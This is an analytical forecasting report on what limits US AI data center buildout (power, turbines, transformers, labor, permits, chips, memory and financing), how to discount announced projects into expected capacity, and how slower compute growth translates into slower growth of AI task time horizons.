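Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) estimate in *US Grid Constraints* that spare grid capacity across the US will run out by 2027. They expect the country to add about 15 gigawatts of dependable supply a year, rising to more than 20 by the end of the decade, while yearly data center additions grow from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 in 2030. Solar farms and batteries add little to the supply figure because they can't be relied on through a long evening peak. The researchers work for SemiAnalysis, a research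 firm that sells energy and data center forecasts, and outsiders can't check most of its model. The PJM shortfall, which doesn't depend on that model, also suggests that spare capacity is running out.

The dates utilities give for supplying power are unreliable. Ontiveros and colleagues describe a common pattern in which a utility promises 500 megawatts for 2027 and later moves the date to 2029, often without paying a penalty. A forecaster who finds such a date in a press release should treat it as the earliest possible one.

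### Turbines, engines and transformers

Most new dependable power plants in the US burn gas, and gas turbines are sold out years ahead. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reports that in July GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. By the third quarter, the company expected to end the year with at least 130 gigawatts under contract, at an average price per kilowatt almost 50% above 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*. Data center operators are only about a fifth of its gas customers, so they are competing with utilities around the world.

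Ontiveros and colleagues put the typical wait for a gas turbine at three to four years, up from about 18 months. As a result, developing a gas plant now takes at least four years instead of two, and the most efficient designs can take six.

Transformers have similar delays. They change the voltage of electricity as it moves between the power plant, the grid and the data center, and even a site with its own generators needs them. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate a wait of three to four years for the type that connects a generator to the grid. NYU DRI estimates four to five years, up from 24–30 months before the AI boom. The two estimates probably cover different sizes. Smaller transformers arrive sooner, so anyone planning a site needs to know the wait for the one it will use.

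Buyers who can't get turbines are switching to smaller gas engines and to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier. The engine maker INNIO plans to expand from 3.5 gigawatts a year in 2025 to about 10 by 2030. OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, will run on more than 500 engines of 4.25 megawatts each. Utilities seldom buy such engines, so data centers face less competition for them.

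### Workers, permits and neighbors

SemiAnalysis estimates that US data center construction will be 288,000 workers short in 2027. Electricians are the largest trade, working about 30% of the hours on site. Builders can ease the shortage by assembling electrical and cooling equipment in factories, which Holbrook and colleagues say cuts labor on site by about 63% and licensed electricians' hours by about 85%.

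Estimates of how many workers a site needs vary widely. A speaker quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank, says that a billion-dollar data center takes 1,800 workers two years to build. Holbrook and colleagues' ratios imply a peak of only 2,000 to 2,500 workers for an entire gigawatt campus, which costs many times more. The first figure may count everyone who worked there at any point. Because the estimates differ so much, it is better to treat the labor shortage as a reason to expect delays than to use a specific number in a formula.

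On-site power avoids the grid queue but needs an air permit. Under US rules, a gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year usually needs a full review, which can add years. At the emission rate Holbrook and colleagues use as an illustration, a plant reaches that threshold at about 260 megawatts. A gigawatt site therefore has to use cleaner equipment, accept limits on its running hours, or go through the review.

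Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle in New Mexico, shows how permits and pipelines can delay a data center's power supply. In November 2025 its developer applied to build two gas plants, each with emissions just under the limit. State officials objected that such a narrow margin was unenforceable, and the developer lowered its proposed emissions slightly. After about 7,155 public comments and a decision to hold a hearing, it withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, with about 92% lower nitrogen oxide emissions. In August the state's supreme court suspended the new permit proceedings anyway. The gas pipeline, due in August 2026, is also late, and Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027.

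In Texas, the developer of a proposed 560-megawatt fuel cell plant paid $900 and received its permit in less than four weeks. A forecast for one site should use permit times from that site's state rather than a national average.

Much of the local opposition concerns electricity bills. In some regions, utilities pay power plants to be available, based on forecasts of demand. As ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) points out, a forecast of AI demand can therefore raise household bills before anyone has built a data center. Reason's *The Data Center Price Myth* (2025), an opinion piece, attributes the rise in electricity prices to other causes, but agrees that it is leading communities to stall and block projects.

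The evidence on whether data centers raise electricity prices is mixed. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) cites a study in which growing electricity use was associated with lower average prices at the state level. He also cites an independent monitor's estimate that data centers caused up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states. Pollution is also a concern. Nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in Memphis neighborhoods near Colossus 1 after xAI installed gas turbines. A project can lose its permit even if its opponents are wrong about prices. Evidence on how often projects lose permits this way is still mostly anecdotal, so it's safer to allow for opposition project by project than to apply the same discount to all of them.

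### Processors, packaging and memory

A finished AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Advanced packaging joins the two. Processors, memory and packaging have separate production lines, so upgrading a processor factory adds no finished chips if memory is short. SK Hynix, one of the main suppliers of this memory, expects the shortage to last through 2030.

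Epoch AI's table leaves out memory and packaging, so its lead times for chips could be too short. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that supplies of both advanced chips and other computing components tightened over the past year.

Epoch AI argued that investments of $300 billion would need tens or hundreds of millions of chips, whereas TSMC made only one to two million H100s in 2024. Sales of all AI chips reached about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. The 2024 and 2025 figures aren't directly comparable, partly because one newer chip counts as several H100s. But they show that better designs and existing factories can add a lot of computing power before developers depend on new factories.

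A chip factory that a company approves in late 2026 will start production in 2030 or 2031, so it matters little to forecasts that end before 2030. Until then, supply has to come from existing plants, upgrades and factories already under construction. An upgrade approved now can add to supply from late 2028.

### The case that power won't hold AI back

Three months after the argument about lead times, Epoch AI published *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, which Edelman and Ho helped write. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* summarizes it as "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think." The two positions are compatible, because a developer can find enough power and still have to wait for buildings or chips.

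The strongest reason to expect enough power is that power plants cost little compared with the data centers they supply. In a recent deal, chips for Anthropic cost roughly $35 billion per gigawatt, and the buildings cost about $11 billion per gigawatt. Together, these figures fit an estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, cited by The Information. Holbrook and colleagues put an on-site power plant at about $5 billion. A developer could pay twice that and increase the total cost by only about a tenth.

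Delay costs far more. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a developer can earn $100 billion a year per gigawatt by selling access to models, enough to cover the power plant in about 20 days. That is probably far above the average, because developers also use chips for research and free users. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $105 billion in August 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026). Their estimated capacity was 3.3 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and has grown since, so they earn at most about $32 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, they would need at least two months to earn the cost of the plant. Even at a quarter of that rate, waiting two years for a cheaper grid connection would be a poor decision.

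Colossus 1 is the most famous example of paying to build faster. xAI opened it in 122 days with about 140 megawatts. According to Works in Progress, the grid could at first supply only 8 megawatts, and xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on site. xAI also had to add large batteries because the site's power use jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which wears out generators. A rich and determined company can build this fast when it can get generators immediately, but a gigawatt site needs several times as many generators, a larger gas supply and usually a stricter permit.

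Other companies have followed. In December 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that nearly every major AI cluster outside Elon Musk's companies ran on grid power. By September 2026 it was tracking firm orders for 75 gigawatts of on-site generation for AI, including about 20 gigawatts ordered in a single quarter. It expects only about 3 gigawatts of US data center capacity to be running on such power by the end of 2026. The IEA, which tracks these projects by satellite, also finds that many are at an early stage. The orders show that buyers will pay for on-site power, but it isn't yet clear how quickly builders can turn the equipment into working sites.

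Data centers could also use the grid more flexibly. Grid operators build for a few hours of extreme demand each year, so much of their capacity sits idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that if data centers partly shut down at those peaks, cutting their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, the US grid could serve another 76 gigawatts. For a site that normally runs at full power, that cut equals 22 hours of complete shutdown, or 44 hours at half power. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a Duke study that puts the available capacity at roughly 100 gigawatts, with no new power plants or lines.

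These numbers are larger than the whole industry's current use, and losing 22 hours would affect a developer very little. The obstacle is mostly institutional. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* notes that no framework rewards large users for cutting demand when power is short, and that regulators often assume data centers can't cut it. New rules could change this faster than anyone could build 76 gigawatts of power plants. But until grid operators offer such connections widely, a forecast should count only the sites that have signed up for one.

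Solar panels with batteries need neither air permits nor gas pipelines. Where panels average a fifth of their rated output, supplying a constant gigawatt takes at least 5 gigawatts of panels, plus enough batteries for the night and for cloudy days. Commonly used batteries discharge within a few hours. Off-grid solar is also harder to protect against short circuits, because panels and batteries deliver too little extra current to trip ordinary circuit breakers reliably. Engineers can solve this with additional equipment, which adds to the cost. Energy Innovation's *Dodging the Firm Fixation for Data Centers and the Grid* proposes combining clean power with better transmission and flexible demand, so that solar doesn't have to supply all the power.

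The price argument works better for one developer than for the whole industry. A rich buyer can always pay to move up the queue. Holbrook and colleagues describe a resold turbine slot that cost 16% more than the original price, or 46% more with all costs included, and got its buyer a turbine years earlier. But the resale didn't increase the world's supply of turbines. High prices do that only when manufacturers expand, as the engine makers are doing, and expansion takes time. Power is therefore a weak reason to expect OpenAI or Anthropic in particular to run short in 2027, though it is a better reason to expect that some company will. By 2030 manufacturers will have had several years to respond, so the case for a lasting power shortage is much weaker.

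### Whether the money runs out

Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. If spending then keeps growing 1.7x a year, it will reach nearly $6 trillion in 2030. The largest companies have mostly paid from operating cash flow, the money their existing businesses bring in. Their capital spending is now nearly as large as that cash flow, so they would need higher earnings, new shareholders or debt to increase it further.

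So far, lenders have been willing to finance AI compute. Anthropic announced a $50 billion expansion in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies almost $50 billion of debt behind this expansion. Lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75% on the largest part of this protected debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection. Broadcom's promise explains only part of that gap, because the protected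 lenders are also repaid first.

The other $15.2 billion pays for 1.43 gigawatts of data centers at five sites. Several developers are building them at the same time, and Google partly guarantees the rent.

The interest rates suggest that Anthropic could have afforded to borrow the same amount without Broadcom's guarantee, if lenders had offered it. Paying 8.5% instead of 5.75% on $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year, while Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. It is less clear whether anyone would have lent that much without the guarantee.

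Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That seems right for Anthropic over the next year or two, because Forkast describes preliminary talks on a second deal of $36 billion with the same structure. But the lenders behind the first deal want to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. If every gigawatt needed a guarantee like the one in that deal, Broadcom and companies like it would have to guarantee roughly $600 billion. These guarantees would also tend to come due together, because a slump in AI would hurt both Anthropic's revenue and the resale value of the chips.

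Smaller companies already have more trouble raising money. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from three cloud companies that rent out AI chips, calls capital the primary bottleneck. Developers of on-site power often get stuck before they start because lenders want a customer under contract, the customer wants a credible schedule, and the developer can't offer one without money for equipment deposits. A shortage of money would therefore affect smaller builders first and shift the market toward companies with rich backers.

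Anthropic's deals also weaken the assumption behind the 2035 date. Lenders paid for new data centers before they knew what the previous ones would earn, so the steps overlapped. Revenue has also come in faster than the argument assumed. Over the next few years, lead times therefore seem more likely to slow growth from 2.2x to about 1.8x to 2x than to 1.6x. A slowdown to 1.6x would become more plausible if AI revenue disappointed lenders and they started waiting for results before funding more data centers.

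### Finding which constraint binds

A forecaster can find the binding constraint in a given year by estimating how much of each input could be working by then, converting everything to the same unit, and taking the smallest amount. Each estimate starts with what companies have already ordered or begun to build, and includes new orders only if their lead time is shorter than the time left. In late 2026, a forecast for 2028 can include some data centers and gas engines that nobody has ordered yet, but no new chip factories and no new orders for GE Vernova's turbines. The forecaster adds up inputs that can replace each other, such as grid power and on-site power, but compares inputs that a data center needs together, such as chips and power.

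For a rough US example, suppose chip sales grow 2.5x a year from 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, reaching about 200 million in 2028. If compute per watt improves 1.35x a year from the level of Nvidia's GB200, the chips sold in 2028 would need about 68 gigawatts of IT power. Assuming 70% of them go to the US, the country would have to supply 48 gigawatts for them.

Suppose the grid adds 15 gigawatts of dependable power in 2028 and data centers get all of it, which is a generous assumption. After cooling and other losses, about 12 gigawatts is left for IT equipment. If on-site power triples each year from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2026, it adds another 18 gigawatts in 2028. The total is 30 gigawatts, well short of 48, so power is the binding constraint.

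If chip sales instead double each year, perhaps because memory is in short supply, the US share of the 2028 chips needs only about 24 gigawatts. Chips are then the constraint, and some of the power goes unused until more chips arrive. Since a modest change in one growth rate can shift the constraint from power to chips, a forecast for 2028 should give substantial probability to both shortages. A plan to relieve only one of them could achieve very little.

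The limits on construction are easier to predict for 2027, because most equipment that will be running by then is already on order. In the US, the most likely limits are power, electrical equipment and finished buildings. From about 2029, chips and memory, or the money to buy them, become more likely limits, because engine and turbine manufacturers will have had time to expand, while any new chip factory will barely have opened.

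The forecaster can check the estimate by looking at which inputs are sitting unused. Chips in storage point to a shortage of power or buildings, and empty data halls that already have power point to a shortage of chips. Rental prices for running chips are less useful because a shortage of any input raises them.

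## Turning announced projects into expected capacity

The power estimate for 2028 started from round growth rates. For the next two or three years, a forecaster can do better by starting from named projects. But companies announce far more projects than they finish, and many of the ones they finish are late.

### From a list to a total

The first step is to list every site with its size and planned opening date, giving each phase of a large campus its own line. The next is to sort the lines into four classes. An announced project has a press release or a grid request and little else. A permitted project has its main approvals, such as an air permit or a signed grid agreement. The other two classes are sites under construction and energized sites, which have power and can run chips. For each class, the forecaster estimates the chance that a project is ever finished and how late it is likely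 to be. Expected capacity on a given date is the sum, over all the lines, of:

size × chance of completion × chance of opening by that date, if completed

The table uses US projects due in 2027 as an example. The research firm Sightline Climate counted more than 25 gigawatts of these, with less than 10 under construction (Sims, 2026, *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*). The table rounds these figures to 25 and 10. The split of the other 15 gigawatts and all the percentages are guesses, chosen to show the method.

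| Class | Due in 2027 | Ever completed | Open by end of 2027, if completed | Open by end of 2028, if completed | Expected by end of 2027 | Expected by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | 10 GW | 95% | 70% | 95% | 6.7 GW | 9.0 GW |
| Permitted | 5 GW | 60% | 30% | 80% | 0.9 GW | 2.4 GW |
| Announced | 10 GW | 30% | 10% | 50% | 0.3 GW | 1.5 GW |
| Total | 25 GW | | | | 7.9 GW | 12.9 GW |

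On these guesses, less than a third of the planned capacity opens on time and about half is open a year later. Developers eventually finish 15.5 gigawatts, or 62%.

Sites under construction supply 85% of the capacity that opens by the end of 2027, so the forecaster should spend most of the effort on them. Lowering their on-time rate from 70% to 50% removes 1.9 gigawatts by that date, while doubling the completion rate for announced projects adds only 0.3 gigawatts.

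The total is an average, and the range around it should be wide. If one turbine manufacturer ships late, many sites are delayed together, so the errors in their forecasts don't cancel out.

### How Epoch AI finds and measures sites

Epoch AI's database is the most detailed public list to start from. Epoch's researchers find sites through company announcements, news reports and older databases, and sometimes by accident. For example, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, they found new Amazon and Microsoft data centers while searching for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio.

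They then buy satellite images and look for large cooling units, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories don't have. Older images show when builders cleared the land and finished the roofs. Permits for the backup generators often give the number of buildings and the planned power.

Cooling equipment gives a way to estimate power, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, relating a unit's capacity to its type, its size and the number of fans. The estimate is:

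IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power equipment. At Google's site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Elsewhere its results ranged from 77% to 118% of a reference value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. The researchers once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, unrealistic for a building of that size.

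Epoch AI needs to know which chips a data center contains to convert its power into compute. It usually doesn't know, so it assumes that the owner fills a new building with the chips the owner bought one quarter earlier. The estimate is more reliable when the owner has disclosed the number and type of chips.

Deciding which class a site belongs to also takes judgment. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* describes an image from 23 October 2026 of a data center in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, built by the developer QTS. Three buildings were complete from the outside, with all their cooling units installed, but many cars and trucks were parked beside them, which suggested that crews were still testing equipment. Epoch AI therefore counted no compute there, although someone judging only by the buildings' exteriors would have counted them as open.

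### What the list misses

The database's estimated share of the world's AI compute rose slightly, from 44% in September 2026 to 46% on 3 December, but the 90% range for the newer figure runs from 30% to 79%. The range is wide because both the compute at the listed sites and the world total are uncertain. At the end of November, the database listed 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. If the missing sites have similar chips, the world total could be from 20 to 52 gigawatts.

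Most of the known gaps in Epoch AI's data are data centers that are small, older or outside the United States. Epoch looks mainly for sites of about 100 megawatts or more that opened in 2024 or later, and most of those it has found are in the United States. Amazon's standard buildings can also be missed because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, although each can hold tens of thousands of chips. Some local governments don't publish permits, which hides a site's later phases.

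Epoch AI's list also leaves out planned sites until construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion, so it already excludes most of the projects labeled "announced" in the first table. A forecaster who halves the list because half of all announced projects slip is applying part of the discount twice.

Changes in coverage cause another error. The share has risen since March partly because researchers added sites that were already operating. The list's total therefore grows faster than the world's compute, so growth rates should be calculated from the same sites over time. In the June 2026 file, each line gives a site's running total, so adding all the lines counts the same buildings repeatedly. The file also contains an entry called "TEST for cooling quantities" that duplicates Google's Omaha site.

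### How much slips

Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the US data center capacity due in 2026 would be late or canceled. It counted 140 projects totaling at least 16 gigawatts, of which about 5 gigawatts were under construction. In 2025, according to Sims, developers delayed 26% of announced capacity and pushed back the start of operations for another 10%.

A second estimate may not independently confirm the first. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reports on an outlook by the energy data firm Currence, which tracks 777 large projects. Like the first firm, Currence expects 30% to 50% of the capacity planned for 2026 to be late. It also reports 16 gigawatts planned, about 5 under construction, and slippage in 2025 of just over a quarter plus another 10%. The close agreement suggests that the two firms share data.

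Their figures are also hard to reconcile. Both firms put construction time at 12 to 18 months, so a project that hadn't started by mid-2026 can't open that year. If only 5 of the 16 gigawatts were under construction and none had opened, nearly 70% would be late. Either a substantial part of the 16 gigawatts had already opened when they were counted, or the forecast that 30% to 50% would be late was too optimistic.

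The Financial Times estimated delays using satellite images analyzed by the company SynMax and checked against permit records. According to a summary by the Greek technology site Infocom, almost 40% of the projects planned for 2026 were likely to finish significantly late, often by more than three months. Builders hadn't begun foundation work at 60% of the projects planned for 2027. This estimate has better evidence, because satellite images can show that a project is behind the company's schedule. But it is a share of projects, while Sightline's is a share of gigawatts, and one late campus can delay more capacity than ten late small sites.

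Goldman Sachs expected only half of planned capacity to arrive in the near term, according to The Week's *Data centers*. Without a date for "near term", a forecaster can't test that estimate or put it into the formula.

Results for 2026 are still incomplete, but Epoch AI's data allows an early check on the largest sites. The table shows the six sites that Epoch's June list ranked highest for the end of November, with capacity in thousands of H100-equivalents.

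| Site | Running in early June | June projection for end of November | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 560 | 1,100 | 1,475 |
| Stargate Abilene | 510 | 1,000 | 1,019 |
| Meta Prometheus | 760 | 1,000 | 770 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 0 | 990 | 0 (23 October) |
| New Carlisle | 690 | 820 | 818 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 370 | 740 | 769 |
| Total | 2,890 | 5,650 | 4,851 |

Epoch AI projected an increase of 2.76 million, and about 1.96 million, or 71%, arrived. That is close to the optimistic end of Sightline's range, although these sites were all well advanced in June and should have done better than average. Cedar Rapids accounts for most of the shortfall, and if part of it opened in November, the result is better than 71%. SpaceXAI added much more at Colossus 2 than the June list projected, which offset some of the delays elsewhere.

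Some of the sites that appear to be on time may be late. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, shows compute at the Lake Mariner site in New York rising from 59,000 to 293,000 H100-equivalents on 31 October. The June list gave that same date for the expansion. The builders may have finished on time, or the database may have counted the expansion when its scheduled date passed. To measure delays, a forecaster needs an image or a company statement from after the opening.

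### Why half delayed does not mean half the growth

Headlines about delayed data centers compare what opens with what companies announced, which is far more than they could build. Currence counts about 190 gigawatts of US projects announced since 2024. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, building them all would cost $5.7 trillion, roughly eight times what the five largest technology companies were expected to spend in 2026. So most of these projects can't open on schedule even if every permit and transformer arrives on time. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that proposals for sites over 100 megawatts continued at a record pace in the first half of 2026, so the share of projects that fail will probably rise even if building speeds up.

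Grid requests overstate planned capacity even more. A developer that wants one gigawatt may apply to four utilities and build wherever the first one agrees. The records then show four gigawatts of requests and three of withdrawals, a failure rate of 75%, even though the developer built the full gigawatt it planned.

If developers in Texas withdrew requests at the national rate of 72%, only about 40 of the 143.5 gigawatts in the October 2025 queue would remain. That is still nearly half the grid's record demand, but it is a more useful starting point for a forecast than the full queue.

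A pause in grid approvals also affects the classes differently. If an operator stops approving new connections for six months, sites with signed agreements can keep building, so a forecast for the next year hardly changes. Projects still in the queue open later, which affects a forecast three years ahead. A forecaster who removed the whole queue from the total would overstate the effect on both forecasts.

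The estimates also count a short delay the same as a cancellation. If compute grew 2.5x a year and every data center opened three months late, capacity on any given date would be 20% below plan but would still grow 2.5x a year. If only half the projects were three months late, capacity would be 10% below plan, whereas canceling half of them would halve the new capacity.

Late projects from one year also add to the capacity that opens in the next. Suppose developers plan to open 10 gigawatts in one year and 16 in the following year. In the first year 36% slips, as in 2025, so 6.4 gigawatts open. In the second year half of the new capacity opens on time, and those 8 gigawatts plus the 3.6 left over from the first year make 11.6. That is 1.8 times the first year's total, even though half of the second year's planned capacity is late. Slippage reduces growth when it gets worse from year to year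 or when developers cancel late projects.

After regulators blocked the gas pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, the company issued a legal notice to protect itself financially against delay or cancellation, according to The Week. Epoch AI's November ranking still had an OpenAI site in New Mexico, apparently the same project, reaching 1.75 gigawatts in 2028. Giving it a 50% chance of opening by the end of that year would add about 0.9 gigawatts to the forecast. The actual capacity will probably be much higher or much lower, but such errors partly cancel out over a long list of projects.

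### The largest site in 2027 and 2028

Adding up sites gives total capacity, but the largest training runs depend on the capacity of the largest single site. A forecaster can compare the list of announced projects directly with the trend in that capacity.

Epoch AI's fitted line was at 0.80 million H100-equivalents at the start of June 2026. If it doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 2^(16/7), or 4.9, in the 16 months to October 2027, reaching 3.9 million. In the 19 months to January 2028, it grows by a factor of 6.6, reaching 5.2 million. Both results match Epoch AI's fitted data. The June list had much smaller sites opening on those dates, and the estimates have changed since.

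| Date | Trend (90% interval) | Largest site on the June list | Newer estimate for that site |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of November 2026 | 1.4 million (1.1–1.9) | Colossus 2, 1.1 million | 1.5 million |
| 1 October 2027 | 3.9 million (2.7–5.5) | Google's Goodnight, 2.0 million | – |
| 15 November 2027 | 4.5 million (3.1–6.4) | QTS Cedar Rapids, 3.5 million | 2.3 million |
| 1 January 2028 | 5.2 million (3.6–7.6) | Meta Hyperion, 3.7 million | 4.1 million |

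Only the first row has a result so far, and the trend came closer to it. Colossus 2 itself broke the record, so Epoch AI may still be right that no other site will clearly surpass it before the second half of 2027. A list of projects tends to miss expansions at operating sites because they take less time than new sites. The owner already has the land, the crews and some of the power. For the year ahead, it is therefore better to treat the largest listed site as a likely minimum for the record than as a central estimate.

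Estimates for later dates have moved both up and down. In July, Epoch AI projected 3.5 million H100-equivalents for Cedar Rapids. It had checked the first phase against a 616-megawatt grid request, but the full plan needed more than twice that much power. The projection later rose to 3.7 million, and on 30 October Epoch cut it to 2.3 million. The cut was larger than the total compute of any data center in the world in early October, and it changed a forecast for late 2027 far more than a delay of a few months would.

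The expected date for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana moved the other way, from late 2029 or 2030 to January 2028. The older date was for a cluster of more than 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated in September, puts the first phase at 1.63 gigawatts, so a site of about the same size is now due roughly two years earlier. The new date comes from a Meta blog post, which is a reason for caution. But images showed finished roofs on two buildings by April 2026, and the power stations for a load of 1.8 gigawatts were due in service that December. Part of the site might open before 2028.

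Hyperion also shows why one campus may need several lines on the list. Opportunity Louisiana's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, a state announcement, lists the campus at 5 gigawatts of IT capacity. Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence that this site alone will reach that figure. A forecaster should list 1.6 gigawatts as under construction and the other 3.4 as announced, and give the announced part a much lower probability and a later date.

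A record is a maximum, so the formula for adding up sites doesn't apply to it. Suppose Hyperion has a 65% chance of opening its first phase by January 2028. If it does, the record is 4.1 million. If it doesn't, the record might be around 2.3 million, from Cedar Rapids. The average of the two is:

0.65 × 4.1 + 0.35 × 2.3 = 3.5 million

That leaves out surprises like the one at Colossus 2, whose owner plans to reach 1.5 gigawatts in 2027. That would be about 1.8 million H100-equivalents with its current mix of chips, and more with newer ones. It also leaves out sites whose plans have grown since June. The June list had Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin at 0.9 million H100-equivalents in early 2027, with no later expansion. By November it was the largest planned site in the database, with 2.26 gigawatts due in the second quarter of 2028, although Microsoft had paused work on its second phase in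 January 2025. Allowing for such changes, about 4 million H100-equivalents seems a reasonable central forecast for January 2028. That is a fifth to a quarter below the trend and puts the record about two to three months behind it.

### Chips that wait for power

Chipmakers can keep delivering chips when a data center opens late. The Week quotes a Bloomberg columnist's warning that AI companies could end up with more chips than they have places to run, partly because first-time developers are building almost half of the US data center pipeline.

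Some chips are always idle, because shipping and installation take time. If the total sold grows 2.5x a year and each chip starts work three months after its sale, the chips running today equal all those sold up to three months ago. The idle share is then:

1 − 2.5^(−3/12) = 20%

A six-month delay leaves 37% of chips idle, so a gap of several million chips between sales and use doesn't by itself show a shortage of power. Faster sales growth also widens the gap. If sales grow 4x a year, a three-month delay leaves 29% of chips idle.

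A real shortage would lengthen the delay between a chip's sale and its use. A forecaster could look for that delay in cloud companies' reports of installation times and in satellite images of finished halls with no working substation or generators. The total compute in Epoch AI's list of sites would not reveal it, because Epoch usually infers the chips in a building from its power and cooling. Chips in a warehouse are therefore left out of the total, and a hall that opens half empty can count as full. The list's share of the world's compute is also too uncertain for a comparison with global sales to show a gap of 10% or 20%. Comparing one company's chip purchases with its own sites works better, provided the company rents little space from others.

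New chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a chip that spends six months in storage is 12% less cost-effective than the newest alternative before it has earned anything. Owners who expect a long wait have good reason to delay their next order or sell their place in the queue. A power shortage can therefore lead to weak chip sales later that look like falling demand.

For installed compute, a change in the delay matters more than its length. Suppose the total compute sold keeps growing 2.5x a year while the delay lengthens from three months to six. Running compute then grows only 2.0x that year. If the delay shrinks back to three months the next year, as power arrives and owners switch on their stored chips, running compute grows 3.1x. A forecaster who extended the first year's rate would underestimate the 2.5x trend, and one who extended the second year's rate would overestimate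 it by the same factor.

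## Converting slower compute growth into slower capability growth

A forecaster can use a list of data centers to estimate when a given amount of compute will be available. To estimate when a capability will arrive, such as an AI system that can do a month of programming work, the forecaster also needs a rule for how much capability growth slows when compute growth slows. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive one in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Under their rule, halving the growth rate of a developer's research compute also halves the growth rate of its systems' time horizon.

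The time horizons come from METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI system on more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 50%, but a system's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it solved about a third every time and failed another third every time.

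### From research compute to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues' derivation uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | 50% time horizon |
| C | training compute |
| E | experimental compute |
| A | how many times further current algorithms make training compute go |
| ε | percentage rise in the horizon when effective compute rises 1% |
| λ | how strongly algorithmic progress responds to experimental compute |
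| β | how quickly further improvements get harder to find |

Growth rates in the derivation are natural logarithms of the yearly growth factor. Growth of 4x a year is a rate of 1.39 and growth of 2x is a rate of 0.69, so a fall from 4x to 2x halves the rate. Halving the factor usually doesn't halve the rate. A fall from 2.5x to 1.25x, for example, cuts the rate by about three quarters.

The derivation starts by assuming that the horizon depends only on effective compute, through some smooth function F:

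Y = F(A × C)

Better algorithms and more training compute are therefore interchangeable. The next assumption is that algorithms improve through experiments:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

In the equation, progress speeds up with more experimental compute and slows as improvements accumulate, because researchers find the easy ones first. The equation has no term for researchers, so it rules out software-only acceleration by assumption. Even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would not speed up progress in this model without more chips.

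If experimental compute grows steadily, algorithmic progress settles at a steady rate too. When A grows too slowly, E^λ pulls ahead of A^β and progress speeds up, and when A grows too fast, the opposite happens. The two balance when:

growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that half of any departure from this balance disappears within months if compute keeps growing as fast as it has, so they ignore the adjustment period.

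The horizon's growth rate is ε times the growth rate of effective compute, which is the sum of the growth rates of C and A. If training and experimental compute keep the same shares of total research compute, all three grow at the same rate, and:

growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ / β) × growth rate of research compute

The last step is to show that ε is constant. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon and research compute both grew at roughly steady rates. With λ and β fixed, that is possible only if ε was constant, which means each doubling of effective compute multiplied the horizon by the same amount. If that relationship continues, the horizon's growth rate is a constant multiple of research compute's growth rate, so the two slow in proportion.

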